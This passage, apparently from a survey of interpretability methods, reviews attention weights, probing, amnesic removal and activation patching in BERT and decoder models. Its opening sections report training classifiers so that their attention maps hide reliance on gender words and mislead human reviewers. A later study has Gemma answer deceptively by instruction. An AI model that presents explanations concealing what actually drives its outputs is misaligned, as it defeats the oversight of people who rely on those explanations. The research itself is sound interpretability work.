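If the forbidden words have half the weight, the penalty is 0.69λ, where the constant λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty falls towards zero as their weight does.

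One task was to tell whether a short biography described a man or a woman. Pruthi and colleagues had labelled the biographies by their pronouns, so a classifier that ignored the pronouns would often be wrong. A BiLSTM put 96.8% of its attention weight on the pronouns and had an accuracy of 100%, which fell to 63.3% without the pronouns. After training with the penalty, it put almost no weight on the pronouns, but its accuracy was still 100%.

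When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention weight on pronouns to exactly zero, the BiLSTM still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly, because its recurrent layers had moved information from the pronouns to neighbouring words. A network that couldn't move information between words instead made the pronouns' vectors longer, so that even a tiny weight passed on enough information.

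In another task, the classifier had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians, and gender was a useful clue in the data. Three graduate students saw biographies with words highlighted according to the attention weights and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions with the original weights and for none with the manipulated ones, although the classifier was about equally accurate in both cases. They also rated the manipulated highlights nearly as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00).

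The same training worked on BERT. In the surgeon task, the average weight on gender words fell from 13.9% to 0.01%, and accuracy stayed at 97.2%. A tiny weight on "river" would therefore be poor evidence that a model doesn't use the word. This doesn't show that attention weights are usually misleading, because ordinary models are trained without this penalty.

### A weight ignores the size of what it multiplies

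Most of these tests used classifiers with a single attention layer just before the output. In a transformer, attention also mixes information between words, and most attention heads are many layers from the output. The 2019 results therefore don't apply directly to transformers, but a transformer's attention weights can mislead for related reasons.

A head multiplies each weight by a vector, and the length of that vector matters as much as the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure a position's contribution as

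contribution = weight × length of the vector that the head passes on from that position

In the earlier map of "muddy river bank", the made-up head at "bank" gave "river" a weight of 0.84 and "muddy" a weight of 0.11. If the vector from "river" has length 0.2 and the one from "muddy" has length 4, multiplying each weight by its vector's length gives contributions of 0.17 and 0.44. "Muddy" contributes more than twice as much as "river", although the map shows a thick line to "river" and a faint one to "muddy".

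Real vectors usually differ less in length than those in this example. In BERT, lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their average. Even in the head with the most variation, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest, compared with 20 times here. For ordinary words, the rank correlation between weight and length was close to zero (-0.06), so weights are a rough but reasonable guide to how much each word contributes.

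Attention weights are a bad guide to how much information comes from special tokens and punctuation. BERT places a separator token after each passage, and many heads give it a large weight. But the correlation between attention weight and vector length for this token was -0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors, and the token contributed little information.

Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank), while their attention weights had almost no relation to frequency. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words like "the" through their shorter vectors, and a map of attention weights doesn't show this.

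A vector's length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and a long vector may have no effect on the output if later layers don't use its direction.

### Weight on the first token

The separator is BERT's version of an attention sink. Clark and colleagues suggested that BERT's heads attend to it when no other token is relevant. A head that gives most of its weight to a token with a short vector adds almost nothing to the running sum. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements support this explanation.

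In decoders, the sink is usually the first token, which every later position can attend to. Dangal and Shakya (2026) came across it in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* when they measured how attention weights fall with distance. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average weight on a token 95 positions back was about 13% of the weight on a token 5 positions back. At 100 positions, it jumped to 367%. They attribute the jump to cases where the token 100 positions back was the first in the text.

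A sink can make an important word look negligible. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.90, "river" 0.08 and "the" 0.02, and their vectors have lengths of 0.1, 4 and 4. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector gives contributions of 0.09, 0.32 and 0.08. "River" contributes most of what the head adds, but it would hardly be visible on a map shaded by attention weight.

A sink with a short vector also limits how much a layer mixes information between positions. The head then barely changes the vector at "bank", which is useful if that vector already contains the necessary information. A large weight on the first token may therefore mean that the head has little effect on the vector it is updating.

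### Positions that no longer hold one word

The case where the position of "a" held information about Zambia is not unusual. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated from gradients how much each input token contributes to each of BERT's vectors. A token's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last.

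The labels are still somewhat informative, however. The token at a position usually remained the largest single contributor to that position's vector, and most of the rest came from nearby words. Brunner and colleagues could also usually work out from a vector which token it had started as, though less reliably in later layers. A link from "bank" to "river" in layer 10 is therefore a link to a vector from which "river" can probably still be identified, though most of its content comes from other words.

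They also proved that in long texts, different weights can produce the same output from a head. For example, if three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give an average of 2. In general, this can happen once a text has at least two more tokens than each value vector has numbers. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so it can happen in texts of 66 tokens or more.

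This proof doesn't stop attention maps from showing where a head's information came from, because the head computes only one set of weights, even though other sets are possible. The proof is a bigger problem for interpreting the size of each weight. When Brunner and colleagues calculated which part of the weights affects the output, the large weight on the separator in BERT's middle layers disappeared.

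### Tracing weights back to the input

To account for mixing, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, combined the maps of all layers. A layer adds its attention output to the vector that was already there, so they treat each new vector as half old vector and half attention output. If W is a layer's attention map, averaged over its heads, and I is the identity matrix (each position keeping its own content), the adjusted map is

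A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Their first method, attention rollout, multiplies the adjusted maps of successive layers. Suppose that in "She rowed down the river to the bank", the second "the" attends to "river" with a weight of 0.8 in layer 1, and "bank" attends to that "the" with a weight of 0.6 in layer 2. The adjusted weights are 0.4 and 0.3. Through this path, "river" therefore contributes 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, of the vector at "bank", even if "bank" never attends to "river" directly. Rollout adds up all such paths. The second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities, so each path can carry only as much as its smallest weight, which is 0.3 in this example.

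Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table shows the rank correlation between these changes and the weights at the position used for the prediction.

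| Layer | Weights alone | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 4 | -0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the first layer, where each position still held a single word, the attention weights alone had a correlation of 0.69. They were much less informative in later layers, as expected if mixing causes the problem.

But the improvement didn't carry over well to a pretrained model. When the methods were tested on film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, none had a correlation with gradients above 0.14. Rollout ignores the feed-forward networks and the lengths of the vectors, and it weights attention and the residual connection equally everywhere. In a decoder it also favours early tokens, because more positions can attend to them.

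Even where rollout works, it doesn't show which answer a word supports. For one of the transformer's correct predictions, both methods gave large weights to the subject "article" and to the misleading plural "systems". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) addresses this by combining attention with gradients to produce a separate map for each possible answer. It also objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with plain attention weights and used no benchmark independent of the model. The first objection is reasonable. But an independent benchmark, such as words that people consider important, would test whether a map is plausible rather than faithful, because a faithful map has to match the model even where the model is wrong.

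### Testing explanations of larger models

More recent studies have tested attention in decoders with billions of parameters. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters by keeping only the words with the largest weights:

1. Average the attention weights over all heads and layers, and keep the 20% of tokens that receive the most.
2. Delete the other tokens, or replace them with tokens from other texts.
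3. Calculate how much of the prediction remains: (score with the kept tokens − score for an empty text) / (score for the full text − score for an empty text).
4. Repeat this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that the chosen tokens beat.

In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the chosen tokens might be "gorgeous" and "seductive". If the score for "positive" is 0.50 for an empty text, 0.78 for the full text and 0.72 for the two words alone, the two words keep 0.22 of the 0.28 increase over the empty text, or 79%. If they beat 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%. A win rate of about 50% would mean that attention does no better than chance.

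Some results depended heavily on step 2:

| Model and task | Win rate, other tokens deleted | Win rate, other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, same task | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

For Llama-3.2 on pairs of sentences, attention looks like a good explanation by one method and worse than random by the other. Deletion leaves a fragment unlike normal text, while replacement keeps the length but adds words that may point to a different answer. Neither is clearly the right test, so Basu and Chakraborty recommend using both and trusting a result only when the two methods agree, as they do for Qwen.

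The drop of 44 percentage points was the largest they found. In 23 of the 28 combinations of model and task, attention stayed on the same side of their 55% threshold for positive evidence with either deletion or replacement.

The study also casts doubt on gradients, which the critics of 2019 had used to judge attention. When words were deleted, those chosen by gradient did worse than random ones in 14 of 28 combinations, while those chosen by attention did worse in only 4. Weak agreement between attention and gradients may therefore sometimes reflect a problem with the gradients. Attention might also score higher with a better choice of heads, because an average over all heads includes those that put most of their weight on a sink.

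Win rates had almost no correlation with how well the chosen words matched the words people had marked as important, so an explanation that looked sensible to a reader was no more likely to be faithful.

### Changing the weights to see whether behaviour follows

Researchers can also change the attention weights inside a working model. Dangal and Shakya did this to test whether models rely on attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation to keep track of earlier text. They added a constant of up to 2 to the matching score of every such token, in all heads and layers. At the highest setting, the average weight on these tokens, measured five positions back, rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama-3.2-1B. These increases of 16% and 24% are relative to the original weights, not shares of all attention.

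The extra attention made no significant difference to how well GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B used earlier context. In OPT-1.3B, it helped at some short distances and hurt at some longer ones. Llama-3.2-3B did worse, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these words matter because of what their vectors contain, not because of how much attention they receive.

The experiment is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its term in the softmax by e², or about 7.4, so an increase of 16–24% is surprisingly small. Either these tokens already had most of the weight, or averaging hid larger changes in individual heads. The increase was also checked only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the null results are for longer distances.

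Dangal and Shakya's second experiment partly contradicts their interpretation. They gave the models four facts about people with invented names and tested whether the right name ranked above the other three. With the target fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84% of the time, Llama-3.2-1B 58.5% and GPT-2 10%. This is the order one would predict from the attention weights, which fell with distance most slowly in OPT and fastest in GPT-2, although Dangal and Shakya say the results are the opposite of what the weights would predict. Better evidence for their view is that OPT and Llama did better at longer distances, where weights are smaller, though the facts in those texts were also further apart from each other.

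In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) asked ten models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, but models often answered no when X was false, because they evaluated whether X was true instead of whether the speaker believed it.

For false claims, the last token of the prompt put a larger share of its attention on the claim when the model answered wrongly. This was true in all ten models, and the difference was significant in nine, even after controlling for the claim's length. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 2.2% for wrong answers and 1.6% for right ones.

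This alone doesn't show that attention to the claim caused the mistakes, because fact-checking could come first and increase the attention. To test this, Nguyen and Salim reduced the attention by subtracting a constant from the matching scores between the answer's tokens and the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false claims rose from 59% to 71%. When they asked whether the same false claims were true, accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model had not simply become more likely to say yes.

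None of the other nine models clearly improved. Some already answered almost every question correctly, so they had little room to improve. But three Qwen 3.5 models started with an accuracy of 58% to 65% over all claims, which changed by at most one percentage point. These models also attended more to the claim when they answered wrongly, and two of them had some of the largest shares. In such models, attention to the claim may be a symptom of fact-checking, or the information may reach the answer through other positions in the prompt. An instruction not to check facts worked much better, raising average accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for phrases such as "I believe" and "I think".

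### Which claims the weights can support

An attention weight is an exact record of one step in the model's calculation. Together with the lengths of the vectors it multiplies, it supports claims about which tokens a head reads from, for example that the head links objects to their verbs, or nouns to the words that determine their meaning.

In the first layer, one can also say that the information came from the word "river", because each position still holds only its own token and, in some models, its place in the text. In later layers, that claim needs evidence about what the vector at "river" contains.

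Attention weights alone can't show that the model wrote about fishing because of this link. Later layers may not use what the head added, or "bank" may receive the same information by another route. To support the claim, an experimenter would have to show that blocking the link makes fishing less likely, and that blocking a similarly weighted link to an irrelevant word makes little difference. If blocking the original link has no effect, redundant heads may be compensating.

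## Tests that change the vectors and watch the output

Researchers use probes and attention maps to observe a model without changing its calculation. To test whether the model uses the information these methods detect, they change a vector partway through the calculation and compare the output with that of an unaltered run. They can remove one kind of information from the vector, or replace the whole vector with one from the model's run on another text.

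### Removing what a probe has found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a test that makes a model "forget" a property:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the vectors.
2. Remove the part of every vector that lies along the probe's directions.
3. Train a new probe on what remains. If it still beats always guessing the most common label, remove its directions too, and repeat.
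4. Pass the altered vectors on to the rest of the model and measure how much its predictions change.
5. Do the same with an equal number of random directions.

For a probe with weights w, the removal in step 2 is a projection:

v′ = v − (w·v / w·w) w

Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the average vector at "bank" is (2, 1) in sentences about rivers and (−1, 0) in sentences about money. A probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) gives these vectors scores of 2 and −0.6. A positive score means "riverside". Since w·w is 1, the projection subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the riverside vector, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The money vector becomes (−0.64, 0.48). Both vectors now score 0 on this probe, so its score no longer distinguishes them.

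The two vectors still differ, however, and a new probe with weights (0.8, −0.6) would give them scores of 1 and −0.8. Removing that direction as well reduces both vectors to (0, 0), which erases the sense along with all the other information they held.

Removing random directions in step 5 shows how much damaging the vectors in general harms the model's predictions. For example, removing the direction (0, 1) leaves (2, 0) and (−1, 0), which are still easy to tell apart. If the model still predicts fishing after one "bank" and cash after the other when random directions are removed, but not when the probe's directions are removed, it probably uses the sense.

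### Grammar that BERT uses and grammar it ignores

Elazar and colleagues applied the test to the last layer of BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 numbers. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it predicted correctly about 94% of the time before they removed anything.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction without them | Word prediction without random directions |
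|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the boundaries of phrases quite well, yet removing that information did no harm. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT's output step seems to use that information. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing them left only about 30 of the 768 directions, and random removal did almost as much damage.

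The finding about phrase boundaries also applies only to that layer and set-up. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.2 to 0.4. The boundary information mattered most in the middle layers, so BERT may no longer use it by the last layer.

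Removing part-of-speech information mainly affected BERT's predictions of function words. When the word was hidden, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on articles and similar words, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Predicting a noun such as "bank" would presumably depend more on information about meaning, which these experiments did not remove.

Removing information from one layer doesn't keep it out of later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. They altered the vectors of all the ordinary words in the text, but their method removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers could rebuild the parts of speech from other traces. A model that loses the sense of "bank" at one layer might likewise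 recover it from "river".

### What else goes missing

The directions a probe finds may encode more than the intended property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the BERT experiments with methods that remove fewer directions.

Mean projection uses the averages of the classes instead of a trained probe. In the example with "bank", the averages differ by (2, 1) − (−1, 0) = (3, 1). Projecting out that direction moves both averages to (−0.1, 0.3), so one removal makes them identical but leaves part of the vector. *LEACE* (2023) presents a related method, with a proof that no linear probe can recover the property afterwards. In that paper's test on parts of speech, 20 rounds of repeated probing removed 360 dimensions, and a probe still did better than guessing the most common class.

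The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words after each kind of removal. The figures in brackets are its accuracy when the same number of random directions is removed instead.

| Property | Repeated probes | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
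| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With repeated probes, removing random directions did more damage than removing the probes' own directions in two of the three cases. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that this method can't establish a causal link in those two cases. But the random control was hardly fair. For grammatical relations, it removed 779 random directions from vectors of 768 numbers, which leaves nothing. The probes' directions overlap, so removing them leaves a little of each vector.

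The newer methods give a clearer result. Removing information about grammatical relations lowers BERT's word-prediction score by 7 to 15 points instead of 85, while removing random directions barely changes it. So BERT does use this information when it predicts words, but most of the original 85-point drop came from other damage to the vectors.

Even a more precise method can remove information that correlates with the sense. Suppose that the second number in the "bank" example records whether a scene is outdoors. River banks usually are, so the averages differ in that number too, and mean projection removes that difference along with the sense. If the model then stops predicting "fish", the cause may be the loss of the setting rather than the sense. Elazar and colleagues similarly warn that the classifier in their own method can rely on any feature that correlates with the label.

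They tried to check for this by adding the correct labels back to the altered vectors and retraining the output step. If prediction recovers, the missing property is enough to account for the damage. With mean projection and LEACE, accuracy returned to about 97% for all three properties. But a label can also carry information about whatever correlates with it. For example, a label marking "bank" as a riverside also indicates that the scene is probably outdoors, and the retrained output step could use that information. A better safeguard is to choose sentences in which the word's meaning and the setting vary separately, such as some about cash machines in the street and others about paintings of river banks.

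### When readable information has little effect

Bracket sequences offer a cleaner test, because the experimenter knows exactly what a model needs to solve them. In "( [ { } ] )", each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. The depth, or number of open brackets, goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on such sequences. They measured accuracy on brackets whose partner was at least ten positions away.

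Probes could read bracket depth and the distance between brackets from the vectors, though not perfectly. In the harder versions of the task, predicted and true depth correlated at about 0.67. Removing the depth directions did not change accuracy, and removing a few distance directions changed it very little. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked the second layer's attention link to the matching open bracket, accuracy fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link.

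The link matters so much because the open bracket determines which closing bracket the model should produce. Once the head has fetched the open bracket, the model no longer needs the depth. Depth and distance may still have helped the head find the right position. Sharma and colleagues found signs of this when they altered the queries and keys, so it would be wrong to say that the model never uses this information.

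They saw much the same in short English sentences where a verb had to agree with its subject. Blocking one link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four trained models. The fourth presumably had another route. Disrupting six attention heads in Pythia-410M had a small effect, which suggests that a larger model is likely to have many routes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for a similar gap in Google's decoder Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". A probe could detect from the model's vectors whether a statement was in fact true. They then split the vectors into the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to small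 changes in them. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers (for a set of 54 features), compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. With 16 features in each set, the shared features flipped 12–13% and the probe-only features about 6%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%.

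Those results still show that a large probe weight is a poor guide to what the model uses. A feature can point in exactly the same direction as the probe but rarely be active. The results don't show that what the probe found was irrelevant, because removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, and 16 features chosen for both their alignment and their activity flipped nearly as many.

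The flips also don't show that the features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, which Tiwari and colleagues treat as a sign of consistent causal control. But the model had answered "True" 710 times before the change, so it switched 12% of its "True" answers and 4% of its "False" ones. A general push towards "False" could produce much of this pattern.

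### Changing the category of a named thing

The test closest to word meaning concerns what kind of thing a name refers to. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction for each category, such as "part of France" or "baseball player". They first checked whether the directions could identify the right category from the vector at a name. Then they subtracted one direction and added another. After "Paris is part of", for instance, they would subtract the "France" direction, add the "Germany" direction and check whether the model now preferred "Germany".

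| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B, category identified | Llama 3.2 3B, answer changed | Qwen3 14B, category identified | Qwen3 14B, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| People | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |

The successful edits are good evidence that these directions affect the model's answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the edits worked 56% of the time on average, while edits of the same size in random directions worked 0.14% of the time. When an edit fails to change the answer, the model may still use the information. Qwen3 14B, for example, may store an organism's category in a form that these directions capture only partly, or its later layers may recover the original category from elsewhere.

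Sakata and colleagues also tested whether related facts changed to match an edit. Moving Tiberias from Israel to Morocco should also put it in Northern Africa and in Africa, and in Llama 3.1 8B it did. Across all edits that should have changed a place's country, region and continent, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. If the model worked out the continent from the new country, the continent should not change twice as often as the country. The edits seem to move a place to a broad part of the world more reliably than to a particular country.

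These edits are large. For Pythia, Wang and colleagues instead measured how sensitive the prediction error is to small changes in the vectors, and what share of that sensitivity falls along a probe's directions. For broad meaning classes of nouns and verbs in the 1B model, this share peaked within roughly the first thousand of 143,000 training steps and then declined, although it stayed above that of a control probe. The probe for noun classes later reached a steady, high score. A class of meaning can therefore remain easy to read after the error's sensitivity has largely shifted to other directions. The model may still rely heavily on that information, because removing it completely might do much more damage than small changes do.

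### Copying a vector from one run to another

In activation patching, which Feucht and colleagues used on attention heads, the experimenter copies a whole vector from one run (the source) into the same place in another (the target), so there is no need to decide which directions hold a property. If the target's output moves towards the source's, something in the copied vector affects the output.

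Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that the results of these tests can differ from probe results in both directions. They studied an image transformer that counts objects. In its middle layers, copying the vector at an object's position from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes could read the total only poorly from such vectors. In the final layers, probes read the total with over 90% accuracy at the same positions, but copying those vectors did not change the answer.

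A patching result is informative only to the extent that the model's design doesn't already determine it, and the design determines part of the second result. The model takes its answer from a special summary position, so after the last layer, replacing the vector there replaces the answer, and changing the vectors at other positions has no effect on the output.

### Two meanings followed through three decoders

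Scott and colleagues ran the most direct test here of whether a model uses a word's vector in context, using patching on ambiguous words. They compared GPT-2 (117 million parameters), Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They started with 190 pairs of homonyms and 97 pairs of polysemes, words whose newer meaning grew out of an older one, such as "mouse" and "cloud". They drafted the sentences with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and edited them by hand.

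In the first experiment, they measured the cosine distance between the word's vectors in the two sentences at every layer. They also passed each layer's vector directly to the output step, a technique called the logit lens, to see which next token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. They compared the two sentences' predictions using KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ.

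In the second experiment, they copied the word's vector from one sentence into the other, let the model finish, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence. The table gives the results for homonyms, with the patching figures for one of the two directions.

| Model | Distance in early, middle and late layers | Top-ten overlap after patching early, middle and late layers |
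|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 0.34, 0.79, 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.28, 0.73, 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.23, 0.66, 0.95 |

In all three models the vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, while the predictions kept diverging up to the end. Polysemes gave nearly the same results. Scott and colleagues conclude that late layers preserve the difference between the senses in a form that affects predictions but that cosine distance mostly misses.

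This would explain Capone and colleagues' finding that chatbots' ratings of word meaning can agree moderately with people's but not follow the distances between the models' own vectors. The difference between senses is large in the output, which includes the ratings, but looks small in the late vectors from which the distances are calculated.

A third experiment disabled one layer at a time. In GPT-2 and Qwen, disabling an early layer destroyed both the distance between the vectors and the divergence in predictions. In Llama, disabling any layer removed at most about 14% of the distance but at least 95% of the divergence. Scott and colleagues found no feature of the models' design that would explain this difference.

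### How much of the result was guaranteed

Scott and colleagues kept only pairs of sentences that led to different predictions. For the patching experiment, the KL divergence had to exceed 1, and fewer than 40% of the top tokens could match. This left 66 to 86 homonym pairs, depending on the model. The selection partly explains the large final divergence, which therefore can't show how often models distinguish the senses of ambiguous words in general.

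The selection doesn't explain why the divergence rises from layer to layer, but the length of the vectors might. Cosine distance ignores length, while the softmax is very sensitive to it. If the scores for "fish" and "withdraw" are (2, 1) in one sentence and (1, 2) in the other, their cosine distance is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.46. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the cosine distance at 0.2 but raises the divergence to 10.

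These models normally rescale a vector before the output step, which prevents its length from increasing the divergence. The calculation Scott and colleagues describe applies the output matrix directly to the vector. In GPT-2 the average divergence in late layers was 16.45, which would mean that a token almost certain in one sentence had a chance of about one in ten million in the other. After a phrase like "The bank", a model should not be nearly certain of the next token. If the rescaling was missing, the divergence would rise from layer to layer even if the difference between the senses stayed the same, because vectors usually grow longer in later layers of transformers.

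The patching experiment ran the models normally, so this problem doesn't affect it, but its result depends on which position the vectors came from. Scott and colleagues illustrate their method with "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". A decoder's vector at "bank" is the same in both sentences, so copying it from one to the other can't change the output.

However, their published list for this experiment doesn't contain that pair. It has pairs such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", in which the words before "bank" differ. They copied the vector at the ambiguous word, and the strong effect of late layers implies that they also read the prediction there, since a vector copied so late would have few layers left in which to influence a later word.

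At that position, a patch after the last layer must give an overlap of 1, because the output step receives the same vector as in the source sentence. After a patch a few layers earlier, the rest of the target sentence has only those few layers in which to change the prediction. The overlap of 0.95 in late layers is therefore almost inevitable. It would be just as high for "lamp" or "and", so it isn't evidence that late vectors hold a word's sense.

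The low overlap in early layers is also unsurprising, since the vector at "bank" has changed little from the static embedding that both sentences share. The more informative result comes from Qwen's middle layers, where copying the vector made about two thirds of the top ten tokens match the source. By that depth, the vector already contains much of the context that determines the next word.

That context is not necessarily the word's sense. After "The steep bank" and "The local bank", a model may expect different words because of "steep" and "local" themselves. In other pairs, the grammar changes as well. For example, "can" is a noun in "The metal can holds tomato soup" but a verb in "Yes I can help you now", so different words must follow. This explanation would also fit the finding that homonyms and polysemes behaved alike, although people judge them very differently.

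Scott and colleagues checked whether word order alone could produce the distances. In Llama, the two vectors for a homonym were further apart than the vectors for "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat" (0.55 compared with 0.22 in the middle layers). But the two control sentences share all their words, while the homonym sentences share few, so unambiguous words in unrelated sentences would make a fairer comparison.

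A stronger patching test would use sentences that differ before the ambiguous word but continue identically after it, such as "By the river bank she took out her" and "In the savings bank she took out her". The experimenter would copy only the vector at "bank" from the savings sentence into the river sentence, then check the prediction after the final "her". If "card" became more likely and "rod" less likely, later positions must have used the meaning stored at "bank". If nothing changed, later positions might have drawn on "river" directly, so the experimenter would also need to block their attention to that word. Copying the vector of an unambiguous word, such as "shop", would show how much of the effect comes from the setting rather than the word's sense.

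The proposed explanation of Capone and colleagues' result needs its own test because Scott and colleagues collected no ratings. They measured the prediction of the word right after "bank", whereas a chatbot gives its rating at the end of a prompt that contains both sentences. If the explanation is right, a model's ratings should follow the distances in its middle layers more closely than those in its late layers.
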